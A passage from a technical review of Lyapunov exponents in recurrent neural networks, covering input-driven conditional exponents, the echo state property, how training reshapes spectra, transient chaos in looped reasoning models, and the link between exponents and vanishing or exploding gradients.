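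The long-run growth rates of these differences are the conditional exponents. The standard QR method computes them, with the only change being that the simulation supplies the input at each step. Vogt and colleagues, for example, took the input sequences from their test data. If the statistics of the input stay constant over time, then in theory typical sequences from the same source all give the same exponents. A source with different statistics, such as a larger variance, can give different ones.

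A driven network generally lacks the zero exponent of autonomous continuous-time motion. A state shifted forward along its trajectory no longer stays a fixed time ahead of the original, because the input has not shifted with it.

The conditional entropy rate is the sum of the positive conditional exponents, and the conditional dimension is the Kaplan–Yorke dimension computed from the conditional spectrum. Both describe the states that the network could occupy at one moment, given the entire past of the input. Engelken and colleagues cite a theorem of Ledrappier and Young that, for systems driven by white noise, the distribution of possible states is automatically an SRB measure if the largest exponent is positive. The sum of the positive exponents then equals the entropy rate, whereas for autonomous networks it may be only an upper bound.

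If the largest conditional exponent is negative, the conditional dimension is 0. Peter Baxendale and Yves Le Jan proved that, under some further conditions on the noise, all the copies then converge to a single point, called a random sink, which keeps moving because the input keeps changing. *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (2025) describes this as the state depending on the recent input and not on the initial conditions. The theorem doesn't give the convergence time, and Engelken and colleagues warn that if the transients are very long, the sink may have no practical relevance to a brain.

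### A unit with a long memory and dimension zero

A single linear unit shows how little the conditional dimension can reveal about memory. Let

$$h(t+1)=0.5\,h(t)+x(t),$$

where each input $x(t)$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If two copies receive the same inputs, the difference between them halves at every step. The conditional exponent is $\ln 0.5\approx-0.69$, so the conditional entropy rate and the conditional dimension are both 0.

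Now write out the state after the unit has been running for a long time:

$$h(t+1)=x(t)+\tfrac12x(t-1)+\tfrac14x(t-2)+\cdots$$

The state fills the interval from −2 to 2 evenly across all possible input sequences, and its value encodes the whole input history. The older inputs together contribute at most 1 in either direction, so the sign of the state gives the latest input. Subtracting that input and doubling the result gives the previous state, and repeating these steps recovers the earlier inputs one at a time.

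For example, suppose the state is 0.7. It is positive, so the latest input was +1 and the previous state was $2(0.7-1)=-0.6$. That state is negative, so the input before was −1 and the state before that was $2(-0.6+1)=0.8$. Measuring the state to within a thousandth of the interval's width is usually enough to recover about ten inputs.

A network could use this memory for a task that needs the last ten inputs, but the conditional dimension doesn't measure it. The dimension is 0 whether the unit multiplies its old state by 0.5 or by 0.01, although with 0.01 a readout of the same precision could recover only one or two inputs. The exponent differs between the two units because it gives the rate at which the effect of an old input fades.

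The Kaplan–Yorke dimension does reflect the spread of states if we include the source of the input in the system. For instance, if a doubling map produces the +1s and −1s, the combined system has exponents $\ln 2$ from the source and $-\ln 2$ from the unit. Its dimension is therefore 2, one for the source and one for the interval that the unit fills. According to *Contraction, Criticality, and Capacity* (2025), a contracting network can have a large Kaplan–Yorke dimension because of its input. This can be true of the combined system's dimension, but the conditional dimension is always 0 when all the conditional exponents are negative.

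### How input suppresses chaos

In the standard random network, a fluctuating input makes the dynamics more stable. Engelken and colleagues gave each of 1,000 units its own white noise and used the same noise for every starting state. As the noise became stronger, the largest exponent, the conditional entropy rate and the conditional dimension all fell, and the entropy rate eventually reached zero. The average exponent stayed at $-1/\tau$ because adding input does not change the diagonal of the Jacobian. The spectrum therefore narrowed around its average instead of shifting down as a whole.

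One cause is saturation, which input increases just as stronger coupling does. The hard-tanh network without a leak shows this effect on its own, because its successive Jacobians are practically uncorrelated even without input. Engelken and colleagues note that their formulas for its spectrum still hold with input, once $p$ and $\lambda_1$ take their new values. For a large network at $g=2$ in which every unit receives fresh, independent Gaussian input at each step, mean-field theory gives:

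| Variance of the input | Variance of a unit's current | Unsaturated fraction $p$ | $\lambda_1$ per step | $D/N$ | $H/N$ (nats per step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.0015 |
| 6.5 | 9.8 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The activity becomes more variable as the conditional dimension falls to zero. Both can happen together because the variance describes how far the state moves over time, while the conditional dimension describes the uncertainty that remains about the state once the input is known.

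The other cause, which operates in continuous time, is that input makes the Jacobian change faster, so directions along which disturbances grow become directions along which they shrink before the disturbances have grown very far. *Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks* (Schuecker, Goedeke and Helias, 2016) separates this effect from saturation and derives two thresholds for the coupling strength $g$. At the lower threshold, the Jacobian first has growing directions at a typical moment, and at the higher one, the largest exponent becomes positive. Between them, some disturbances are growing at every moment, but all of them eventually die out. At one example noise level, chaos began at $g=1.48$ instead of 1.

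Schuecker and colleagues also found that chaos begins in the driven network when the variance of the recurrent input to a unit equals the variance of the unit's own current. Both variances can be measured in a simulation without disturbing the network.

They then tested how well a linear readout could reconstruct a past input signal from the network's current state. The memory that came from connections between units, rather than from each unit's own leak, was greatest between the two thresholds. For long delays, memory was best close to the onset of chaos, and total memory dropped steeply just beyond it. The conditional dimension is 0 throughout the range where the memory from connections peaks, as it was for the single unit.

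Engelken and colleagues found that temporally uncorrelated input reduced chaos in all the tanh and threshold-linear networks they tried, but they point out that input can increase chaos in some networks of spiking neurons.

### Inputs that suppress less

The effect of input also depends on the kind of unit. Engelken and colleagues found that independent white noise reduced the entropy rate and the dimension in untrained LSTMs, but some exponents stayed near zero even under strong noise when the forget gates kept most of each cell's value. The largest exponent did not fall below zero at the noise strengths they tried. They suggest this may be because the gates multiply signals rather than just adding them. An LSTM may therefore keep directions in which perturbations fade slowly while it processes input, though results from noise and random weights are a poor guide to text and trained weights.

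The effect of an input also depends on how it is spread over the units. In *Input Driven Synchronization of Chaotic Neural Networks* (2024), every unit receives the same input, and the excitatory and inhibitory weights onto each unit balance exactly. All the units can then follow the same path. On that path they all have the same slope at any given moment, so the Jacobians at different times share the same eigenvectors. With time in units of the leak's time constant, each conditional exponent is simply

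$$\lambda_i=-1+\overline{\phi'}\,\mathrm{Re}\,\mu_i ,$$

where $\mu_i$ is an eigenvalue of the weight matrix and $\overline{\phi'}$ is the slope averaged over time. An input that keeps the average slope low enough makes all the exponents negative, and units that start close together then synchronise.

Common input suppresses chaos much less effectively in networks where inhibition dominates. Engelken, Ingrosso and colleagues (2022), in *Input correlations impede suppression of chaos and learning in balanced rate networks*, studied threshold-linear networks in which strong inhibitory feedback cancels a large constant excitatory input. They added a sine wave that was either identical for all units or had a random phase for each unit. An identical wave raises and lowers the activity of the whole population, and the inhibitory feedback cancels most of the wave. With random phases, the waves average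 out across the population, so the feedback does not cancel them.

At moderate coupling, the amplitude needed to suppress chaos grew as $\sqrt N$ for common input but levelled off for independent input. A network a hundred times as large therefore needs a common input about ten times as strong. At large $g$, independent input needed the larger amplitude.

When a common input varies slowly, it suppresses chaos by silencing the network for part of each cycle. Disturbances shrink at the rate $1/\tau$ while the units are silent and grow while they are active. The largest exponent is the time-weighted average of the two rates. If disturbances grew at a hypothetical rate of $0.1/\tau$ during the active periods, the network would have to be silent for about 9 percent of the time to bring the exponent down to zero. The exponent can therefore be negative even though disturbances grow for long stretches,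 as they do in chaos.

Many of these calculations also assume that every unit receives input. *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network* (2023) considers what happens when only some do. Strong input then directly saturates only the units that receive it, so a stronger signal may not always suppress chaos in the whole network.

### The echo state property

Engineers who use recurrent networks as reservoirs have long wanted the network's state to eventually depend only on the input history, not on the starting state. Herbert Jaeger named this the echo state property in 2001. A network has it for a given input if trajectories from all starting states converge. Wainrib and Galtier (2014), in *A local Echo State Property through the largest Lyapunov exponent*, explain that without this property, the output weights might be fitted to one trajectory during training and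 then applied to a different one during testing.

A tanh reservoir is guaranteed to have the property if the largest singular value of its weight matrix is below 1, because every step then brings any two states closer together. For a large random matrix with independent entries, that value is about $2g$, so the guarantee requires $g<0.5$. Practitioners often use a looser rule and keep only the spectral radius, the largest absolute eigenvalue, below 1. Abbajee, Anderson and colleagues (2026) note in *Error Bounds and Periodic-Point Approximation in Autonomous Echo State Networks* that this rule is in general neither necessary nor sufficient. It is sufficient in their own reservoirs because the weight matrices are symmetric, which makes the spectral radius equal to the largest singular value.

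The largest conditional exponent is a more informative test than one based on the weight matrix alone, because it also depends on the input. Abbajee and colleagues describe it as the usual test in recent work. Wainrib and Galtier calculated that a leak-free random network driven by a particular sine wave stays stable up to a spectral radius of about 1.6, although with zero input it loses the echo state property above 1.

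A negative exponent shows that nearby trajectories converge, but distant ones may not. Consider the single unit $h(t+1)=\tanh(2h(t)+u(t))$ with inputs of ±0.1. Two copies that start at 0.9 and −0.9 keep their signs whatever the input sequence. The exponent is about −1.8 on either side, so small disturbances vanish quickly, but the two copies never converge. With random inputs of ±1, a run of several equal inputs eventually pushes both copies to the same side, and from then on they converge.

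In *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020) define the echo index as the number of such stable responses to a given input. They show that the index can change with the input while the weights stay the same, and that inputs of large enough amplitude reduce it to 1. The tanh unit has an echo index of 2 for the weak input and 1 for the strong one.

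Some tasks require a network to have more than one stable response to the same input. Ceni and colleagues give the example of keeping a running sum modulo $N$, starting from a given number. The network has to respond to the same later inputs in $N$ different ways depending on where it started, so a network with the echo state property could not do the task. A network that does the task could have all negative conditional exponents and a conditional dimension of 0 for each response, but neither fact would show that it was storing one of $N$ numbers.

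### Exponents measured with the input switched off

Exponents are easier to compute with the input set to zero, but they then describe a different dynamical system from the network receiving input. The hard-tanh network in the table has a largest exponent of 0.30 without input, and someone who measured only this would call it strongly chaotic. With the same weights and an input variance above 6.5, the network's state eventually stops depending on where it started.

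In *Advantages of biologically-inspired adaptive neural activation in RNNs during learning*, Geadah, Kerg and colleagues (2020) computed the largest exponents of trained networks with the input set to zero, and used them to interpret how the networks performed. When the task was to predict the next character of a text, the exponents varied widely between networks that performed almost equally well. Geadah and colleagues concluded that exponents were not enough to understand these networks. That may be right, but exponents measured with zero input can't settle it, because the networks receive a character at every step of this task.

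They also used a copying task, in which the network reads a sequence, waits for 200 steps and then reproduces it. An autonomous exponent is more relevant here, because the input does not change during the wait. Even so, the right measurement would use the constant input that the network receives while waiting, and would start from the states the network is in when it finishes reading.

### Repeated input and private noise

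Two trials must receive identical input, including any noise, for conditional exponents to predict whether they will converge. Suppose we run the single linear unit twice with the same sequence of +1s and −1s, but add separate Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each run at every step. The unit still halves old differences, so its exponent stays at −0.69. But the noise keeps creating new differences, so each run fluctuates around the noise-free trajectory with a standard deviation of about 0.12. Across many runs, the states at any one moment form a cloud with a dimension of 1 instead of a single point.

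If we record the noise and replay it in every run, the cloud shrinks back to a point. The dimension is therefore 0 if the noise counts as part of the fixed input and 1 if it doesn't. Engelken and colleagues make the same distinction for networks. Noise that differs between trials thickens the attractor and increases its dimension, and it makes the entropy rate infinite because it adds new detail at every scale.

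Researchers can easily replay the noise in a simulation. In an animal experiment, they can repeat the stimulus, but not the internal noise or the signals arriving from the rest of the brain. If a neuron responds differently each time the animal sees the same film, the circuit might be chaotic, or it might be stable but have received different noise.

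## How does training on a task change the spectrum?

Training adjusts a network's weights until its output matches a target. The weights are then no longer random, so the theory of random networks does not predict the spectrum, and researchers have to compute it for each trained network.

### A chaotic network learns a sine wave

Engelken and colleagues trained an initially chaotic network of 200 tanh units at $g=1.5$ to produce a sine wave without any input. The network's output was a weighted sum of its firing rates, $z=\sum_j w_j\tanh(h_j)$. They used FORCE, an algorithm that David Sussillo and Larry Abbott introduced in 2009. FORCE feeds the output back to every unit $i$ through a fixed weight $u_i$, which is equivalent to adding $u_iw_j$ to each recurrent weight $J_{ij}$. The random weights $J_{ij}$ stay fixed, and FORCE corrects the output weights $w_j$ at short intervals while the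 network runs, which keeps the output close to the target throughout.

Training changed the network's attractor from a high-dimensional strange attractor to a periodic orbit. After training, the largest Lyapunov exponent was zero and the rest were negative, so the entropy rate was 0 and the attractor dimension was 1. The weighted sum of the units traced out a sine wave, although the individual units did not.

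The feedback loop helps explain how one trained set of output weights can stabilise so many directions. While FORCE keeps the output near the target, each unit in effect receives a sine wave as input, and strong enough input suppresses chaos. After training, the network's own output replaces that input.

### How much the sine task dictates

Part of this result follows from the task. A network at a fixed point has a constant output, so a network that produces a sine wave without input must have a state that keeps changing. Its spectrum then includes a zero exponent for shifts along the trajectory, and its attractor dimension is at least 1, whichever training algorithm is used.

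A network can output a sine wave without settling on a cycle itself, because the output need not reflect everything the network does. Suppose half the units produce the sine wave, while the other half are chaotic, send nothing to the first half and have output weights of zero. The output is a perfect sine wave, yet the entropy rate is positive and the dimension could be large. In a densely connected network, leftover chaos would normally disturb the output, so a clean sine wave makes such chaos unlikely but doesn't rule it out. The task therefore requires a dimension of at least 1, and it is an empirical finding about training with FORCE that the network reached this minimum.

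### Three algorithms on one task

Engelken and colleagues also compared three training algorithms on networks of 500 units, again with $g=1.5$. The networks had to respond to a periodic input pulse with an oscillation whose frequency changed over time.

- **FORCE** trained only the feedback loop.
- **Full-FORCE** adjusted all the recurrent weights so that each unit's activity matched that of a corresponding unit in a second network, the teacher.
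- **Backpropagation through time** traced the output error back through the time steps and adjusted all the recurrent and output weights by gradient descent, which means taking small steps in the direction that reduces the error.

Because the pulses come from outside, the relevant exponents are conditional, and none has to be zero. On average over ten networks, the largest exponent was most negative with full-FORCE, and the exponents after it fell more quickly towards $-1/\tau$, the rate set by the leak. The average exponent stays near $-1/\tau$ unless training creates strong self-connections, so full-FORCE mainly made the spectrum narrower.

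The exponents show how quickly a network recovers from a tiny disturbance. In a made-up example, a disturbance halves in about $3.5\tau$ if the largest exponent is $-0.2/\tau$, but in about $14\tau$ if it is $-0.05/\tau$. Conditional dimension and entropy rate can't show this difference, because both are 0 whenever the largest exponent is negative.

The exponents do not show how large a disturbance a network can recover from. Consider a single variable that follows

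$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-x+\frac{x^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The state $x=0$ is stable, and its exponent is −1 for every value of $\varepsilon$. But a disturbance larger than $\varepsilon$ grows instead of fading. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 0.001 leaves the exponent unchanged, but a disturbance a thousand times smaller is then enough to push the system away from $x=0$ permanently.

Lyapunov exponents measure how a network responds to infinitesimal disturbances, but larger ones can have different effects. Engelken and colleagues report that trained firing-rate networks often have several stable states or responses. A large disturbance can push such a network from one to another. Clark mentions a related effect in spiking networks called "stable chaos", where the network recovers from infinitesimal disturbances but removing a single spike can completely change its later activity. To find out whether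 a trained network tolerates disturbances of a realistic size, one has to apply them and observe the response.

### Does gradient descent lower the dimension?

FORCE starts from a chaotic network and leaves most of its weights unchanged. Most trained networks today learn by gradient descent instead, and their activity often ends up with few dimensions too. Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *KPFlow*, studied this reduction in dimension in 500 networks with initial coupling strengths from 0 to 3. Each network received the two coordinates of a point on a circle as input and had to reproduce them after a delay without input.

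Networks with large initial $g$ were chaotic before training, but training quickly made them stable. Whatever the initial $g$, the trained networks typically stored the point on a ring of fixed points. Networks with larger initial $g$ still had higher-dimensional activity after training. Hazelden and colleagues measured this dimension as the number of principal components needed to explain 95 percent of the variance. In an example at $g=2.33$, it was about 40 before training. This is a linear measure, like the participation ratio, whereas the attractor dimension at each fixed point is 0.

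To explain the collapse, Hazelden and colleagues split the effect of one small training step on the activity $z$ into three operations:

$$\delta z=-\mathcal P\,\mathcal K\,\mathcal P^{*}(\mathrm{Err}).$$

The operators act from right to left. $\mathcal P^{*}$ carries the output error backward through time, $\mathcal K$ converts it into the changes that new weights can make to the dynamics, and $\mathcal P$ carries the effects of those changes forward. $\mathcal P$ uses the same products of Jacobians as the Lyapunov exponents.

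They found that $\mathcal P$ acts in many dimensions but $\mathcal K$ acts in very few, about 7 even at $g=3$. This is because a weight change can alter what a unit receives only by adding a mixture of the existing activity and inputs. If the activity and inputs vary along only a few dimensions, so do the possible changes. The same limit appeared in networks with rectified linear units and in gated recurrent units (GRUs), which, like LSTMs, use gates to control their memory.

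Hazelden and colleagues conclude that the collapse comes from the structure of the network as well as from the task. Their argument works best for networks whose activity is simple before training, because low-dimensional changes tend to keep it simple. It is less complete for chaotic networks, where training also has to remove existing high-dimensional activity. A limit on the dimension of each change does not by itself explain how that happens.

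### Chaos that survives training

Gradient descent doesn't always remove chaos or lower the dimension. Farrell (2020), in *Revealing structure in trained neural networks through dimensionality-based methods*, trained networks of 200 tanh units to sort inputs into two classes. Each network received an input for one step and ran without input for nine more, and a linear readout then classified the input. The inputs came from clusters of points, with each cluster randomly assigned to a class.

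Farrell compared networks that started close to the onset of chaos with networks that started strongly chaotic, and computed their 15 largest Lyapunov exponents during training. The dimension in this table is the participation ratio of the network's responses to many inputs, measured separately at each step.

| Inputs | Started near the onset | Started strongly chaotic |
|---|---|---|
| 200-dimensional | Dimension falls; perfect accuracy; the network becomes stable | Dimension falls; perfect accuracy; the network stays chaotic |
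| Two-dimensional, sent to all units | Dimension rises slightly until about step 7; lower accuracy; the network stays near the onset | Dimension rises until about step 7, then falls; near-perfect accuracy; the network stays chaotic |
| Two-dimensional, sent to two units | Little rise in dimension; median accuracy about 75% | Dimension rises more than before training; near-perfect accuracy |

The dimension rises because of the task. When 60 clusters with random classes lie in a plane, no straight line separates the classes, so a linear readout can separate them only if the network first spreads the inputs over more dimensions. Strongly chaotic networks already spread the inputs this way before training.

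The dimension fell for the 200-dimensional inputs even though the task did not require the network to compress them, since a linear readout could separate them from the start. Compression was associated with better accuracy on clusters that the readout had not seen. When Farrell trained the networks with a higher learning rate, meaning larger training steps, compression typically increased and the exponents fell further.

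Chaos probably survived because the task lasted only ten steps. With a hypothetical exponent of 0.2 per step, a disturbance would grow about sevenfold over those ten steps, which a network can tolerate if its responses to the two classes are far apart. After step 10, the chaotic networks began to mix the classes again, while those that had become stable kept separating them. Networks can tolerate less chaos in the task of Hazelden and colleagues, because they had to hold a value through a delay and then keep reproducing it.

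The initial weights may also matter. Mastrovito, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Transition to chaos separates learning regimes and relates to measure of consciousness*, found that the coupling strength at which chaos begins separates two styles of learning. Below it, training tends to reshape a network's internal activity (rich learning), while above it, learning is "lazier" and relies more on the activity that the random weights already produce. A network that learns this way could easily stay chaotic, although the chaotic networks in *KPFlow* show that it doesn't have to.

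Some tasks even require chaos. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024), networks trained to predict the next state of a chaotic system were themselves chaotic.

### How much networks trained on one task differ

Results from one trained network may not apply to another, even if they perform equally well. In 2021, *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* showed that training networks with identical settings can produce qualitatively different solutions.

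Huang and colleagues measured these differences in 3,400 networks trained on four tasks: remembering the latest signal on each of several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing sine waves, and keeping track of a position from speed and direction. For each condition, they trained 50 networks from different random weights, stopping when all had reached about the same error.

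To compare two networks, they fitted each one's activity with a linear rule that predicts the next step from recent ones. They then rotated one rule to match the other as closely as possible and took the remaining difference as the distance between the networks. As a baseline, they split the recorded activity of a single network in half and compared the halves. Distances between networks averaged about ten times this baseline.

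The distances do not measure differences between Lyapunov spectra. In the sine task, for example, every network settles on a limit cycle for each frequency, so its attractor has at most one dimension. Networks can therefore have the same attractor dimension and still differ clearly in their dynamics.

Huang and colleagues found that networks trained on harder versions of a task had more similar dynamics, even though their weights ended up further apart. This was true whether the researchers added channels, lengthened the delay or required a second output. Larger networks were also more alike, as were networks trained with a penalty that favoured sparse or low-rank weights. Richer learning made the dynamics more similar on the training task, but the networks' errors varied more when trials lasted longer than in training.

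*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that networks perform the same rhythm-switching task using several different internal structures, and recommends checking any proposed mechanism across many training runs.

Even when nearly every trained network stores a memory in fixed points, the task may not require it, because repeated runs can miss solutions that ordinary training rarely finds. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another and penalised each for activity that a linear map could predict from the earlier networks' activity. Networks trained the standard way on these tasks tend to store information in fixed points or slowly changing states. The penalised networks instead stored it in activity that kept changing, and they sometimes did better under difficult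 conditions outside the training range.

### Transient chaos in looped models

Looped models apply the same layers repeatedly to a hidden state and then decode an answer from it. The problem doesn't change between loops, so the model is a recurrent network with constant input. *Equilibrium Reasoners* describes one designed to have stable fixed points that correspond to correct solutions.

A looped model that always ends at a stable fixed point has only negative exponents, but disturbances can still grow before the model settles. If a disturbance grows at a rate of 0.1 per loop for 50 loops and shrinks at 0.5 per loop from then on, it becomes about 150 times as large before it fades, even though the exponent is −0.5. This temporary sensitivity is called transient chaos, and researchers can detect it with finite-time exponents, which are growth rates averaged over a limited number of loops.

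Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, looked for transient chaos in looped models that solve Sudoku, mazes, and arithmetic and visual puzzles. For a fixed model and problem, they started the hidden state from each point on a 200 by 200 grid and counted the loops until the decoded answer stopped changing. Nearby starting points took similar numbers of loops on easy problems, but on hard problems the map of loop counts became intricate, and a tiny change in the starting point could make the model take far longer.

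They measured this intricacy by dividing each map into small boxes and averaging the entropy of the settling times within each box. This "basin entropy" rose strongly with the average number of loops a problem took. That correlation alone is weak evidence of chaos, because longer settling times usually have a wider range, which can raise the entropy even if the map is smooth. Magnified views of the maps are stronger evidence. Some models' maps stayed equally intricate at every scale examined, as a fractal does, while others became simpler at finer scales.

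Lai and colleagues trace the delays to saddle points, states that attract trajectories along some directions and repel them along others. Two trajectories that start close together can approach a saddle and leave it on different sides, so one reaches the solution much later than the other. The answers decoded near saddles were almost correct. They were Sudoku grids with repeated digits and maze paths into dead ends. The model changed its answer more often on puzzles where neighbouring trajectories moved farther apart before they met again.

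They argue that modern AI models in general will inevitably reason slowly on hard problems. However, they tested only looped models, so they do not establish this for models that reason by writing out text.

The most direct evidence from Lyapunov exponents comes from a small looped model trained to solve systems of eight linear equations in eight unknowns, using arithmetic modulo 3. Early in training, all its finite-time exponents were negative, and trajectories moved smoothly to the nearest stable fixed point, which usually represented a wrong answer. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong answers lost their stability and became saddles, so trajectories could leave them instead of stopping there. As a result, the share of problems solved rose abruptly, and transient chaos appeared at the same time, with some finite-time exponents becoming positive. The positive exponents appeared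 only for unknowns that required several steps of elimination, not for those that the model could find by direct substitution.

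## Do Lyapunov exponents predict or improve learning?

A recurrent network trained by gradient descent can learn from an error only if the gradient reaches the earlier time steps that caused it. Lyapunov exponents describe how fast the gradient shrinks or grows as it passes back through those steps. Researchers have therefore tried to predict a network's accuracy from its exponents and to improve learning by changing them.

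### Why gradients grow and shrink with the exponents

Backpropagation through time works out how the error $L$ at step $t$ would change if the state at an earlier step $s$ had been slightly different. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x(s)}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x(t)}\,M(t-1)\cdots M(s+1)\,M(s).$$

The product of Jacobians that carries a small disturbance forward from step $s$ to step $t$ also carries error signals backward from $t$ to $s$. A disturbance multiplies it from the right and an error signal from the left, but the singular values are the same in both cases. When $t-s$ is large, the $i$-th singular value is roughly $e^{\lambda_i(t-s)}$, where $\lambda_i$ is the $i$-th Lyapunov exponent. Error signals therefore shrink along directions with negative exponents, which causes vanishing gradients, and grow along directions with positive exponents, which causes exploding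 gradients.

Even small exponents greatly change an error signal over many steps. An exponent of −0.05 per step shrinks the signal to 0.7 percent of its original size over 100 steps, and an exponent of 0.05 makes it about 150 times as large.

A vanishing gradient is a loss of information as well as a numerical problem. If a small change to the state at step $s$ no longer has any effect at step $t$, the error at step $t$ holds no information about what the network should have stored at step $s$. A network that forgets quickly therefore has to learn to remember for longer using error signals that reach back only as far as its current memory.

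Learning also depends on the differences between exponents. The ratio between the strongest and the $m$-th strongest error signal is the condition number $e^{(\lambda_1-\lambda_m)(t-s)}$. If the two exponents differ by 0.1, the ratio after 100 steps is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Even if the strongest signal keeps its full strength, the weaker one then has little effect on the weights. Multiplying the whole gradient by a constant doesn't help, because the ratio stays the same.

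We can use this to count the directions available for learning. If we can tolerate a condition number of 100,000, the usable directions over 100 steps are those whose exponents lie within $\log(10^5)/100\approx0.115$ of the largest exponent. Over 200 steps, the margin is half as wide.

### What the exponents miss over a finite number of steps

As Engelken points out, the link between exponents and gradients is exact only in the limit of infinite time, and training uses finite sequences. A delay line shows how much this can matter. In a chain of 80 units, each unit copies the previous unit's value at every step. A value in the first unit reaches the 41st unit 40 steps later at full strength, and an error signal travels back, also at full strength. But after 80 steps every value has left the chain, so the product of 80 Jacobians is zero and all the exponents are $-\infty$, which on its own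 would wrongly suggest that the network can't remember anything.

A gradient computed over a fixed number of steps depends on finite-time growth rates. Wang's theory predicts these rates for large random networks, but training changes them.

There is also the complication that the gradient for a weight adds up contributions from all earlier steps:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=\sum_{s\le t}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x(s)}\,\frac{\partial x(s)}{\partial\theta},$$

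where the last factor is the immediate effect of the weight $\theta$ on the state at step $s$. When error signals vanish, the most recent steps dominate this sum. The gradient can then look healthy in size even though the part that the task depends on, from 50 steps back, is missing.

### Do better networks have exponents closer to zero?

Vogt and colleagues tested whether exponents correlate with performance in LSTMs on two prediction tasks. For the first, they trained networks of 512 units to predict the next character of *War and Peace*, using 60 random combinations of learning rate and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). They expected that carrying information over many characters would need only one exponent near zero. The results fit this expectation. Networks whose largest exponent was closer to zero had a lower loss on new text, and the overall shape of the spectrum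 mattered less.

The other task was to predict the next frame of motion-capture recordings of people walking, jumping and playing sports. They trained networks of 256 units with 30 different scales of initial weights. Each frame had 20 dimensions, so they expected more of the spectrum to matter. The mean exponent did track the loss, which was lower in networks with a mean closer to zero.

Vogt and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks, but they also varied different settings in each. Changing the scale of the initial weights may move the whole spectrum, whereas changing the learning rate and dropout may mostly affect the largest exponents. Varying the same settings in both tasks would be needed to separate the two explanations. Their spectra also leave out the LSTM's memory cells, where slowly fading directions are most likely to be.

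They suggest using the spectrum to pick good settings early. The spectrum changed most in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then stayed close to its final shape. Computing it adds only about 4 percent to the training time. However, the largest exponent, which was the informative one in the text task, settled much more slowly than the mean.

### Predicting accuracy from the whole spectrum

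Researchers don't know in advance whether to look at the largest exponent, the mean or another feature of the spectrum for a new task. In *Lyapunov-Guided Representation of Recurrent Neural Network Performance*, Vogt, Zheng and Shlizerman (2022) note that the largest and mean exponents can correlate only weakly with performance. They developed AeLLE, a method that learns which features of the spectrum matter.

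AeLLE uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the input from that list, to compress Lyapunov spectra. Another layer learns to predict from the same list how well the recurrent network did its task, so the list has to keep whatever is relevant to accuracy. AeLLE then classifies the recurrent network as good or bad by checking whether the first principal component of the list is above or below a threshold.

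They tried this on three tasks:

- **Sine waves:** 1,200 random networks trained with FORCE to produce a sum of four sine waves.
- **Text:** 1,200 LSTMs with 64 to 512 units, again trained on *War and Peace*.
- **Digits:** 1,600 networks of eight different designs, which read images of handwritten digits one row at a time.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of good networks that a classifier finds (recall) with the share of its picks that are good (precision). If half of the networks are good, a classifier that picks half of the networks at random scores about 0.5.

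| Task | Largest exponent | Mean exponent | First principal component of the spectrum | AeLLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves | 0.504 | 0.705 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| Text | 0.859 | 0.834 | 0.860 | 0.877 |
| Digits | 0.566 | 0.609 | 0.608 | 0.859 |

On text, the largest exponent does nearly as well as AeLLE. On the sine-wave task, the largest exponent does about as well as guessing, while the mean exponent comes close to AeLLE. The autoencoder makes a large difference only on digits.

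The digit task also shows that exponents near zero don't guarantee success. Four of the designs had similar spectra, with many exponents close to zero, but one of them, the coupled oscillatory network, had about ten times the loss of the other three.

Vogt, Zheng and Shlizerman then asked how early AeLLE can predict the final result on digits. Before training, it identified 94 percent of the networks that would end up good, and 77 percent of its selections were correct. After a tenth of the training, its F1 score was 0.89. Judging networks by their loss at that point was 95 percent precise but identified only 17 percent of the good ones. This comparison probably overstates AeLLE's advantage, because the loss method's high precision and low recall suggest a strict cutoff, and a looser one would have identified more good networks. By halfway through training, the two methods had the same F1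 score.

A prediction that works before training must rely on something already present in the untrained network, possibly its design. None of the plain recurrent networks ended up good at the digit task, so a classifier could get 200 of the 1,600 networks right just by recognising their spectra. Design can't be the whole explanation, because AeLLE also separated good from bad networks within the other designs. A stricter test would compare AeLLE with a predictor that is given each network's design and initial settings but not its spectrum.

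AeLLE's success shows that the spectrum contains information about accuracy that simple summaries leave out. It does not show which feature of the spectrum is relevant, and Vogt, Zheng and Shlizerman acknowledge that the method loses some interpretability. It also does not show that changing the spectrum would change the accuracy, because the settings that make a network learn well could separately shape its exponents. Setting up the method takes a lot of computation, since it requires training hundreds of networks on the same task first.

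Zheng and Shlizerman (2025), in *Hyperpruning*, avoid that by comparing each network with a single good one. They wanted to find the best way to prune a language model, which means removing many of its weights so that it takes less computation to run. The unpruned network is the reference. After briefly training the pruned candidates, they discard the half whose spectra are furthest from the reference's and generate some new candidates similar to the survivors. In one example with two candidates, the one that ended up better had the higher prediction error for more than 60 epochs, but its spectrum was closer to the reference's throughout.

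On two standard text datasets, this search took about a tenth as long as one that trains every candidate fully, and the pruned networks it found outperformed the unpruned ones. The method's only assumption is that a network with dynamics similar to a good network's will also be good, and it does not specify which exponents are desirable.

### Pushing exponents towards zero

Engelken went further and changed the exponents directly, with a method called gradient flossing. It trains the network to minimise

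$$L_{\text{flossing}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i^2,$$

which pushes the $k$ largest exponents towards zero. The exponents come from the QR method, and the algorithm differentiates through each decomposition to find out how to adjust the weights. Differentiating the long product of Jacobians directly would run into the very problem that flossing is meant to solve.

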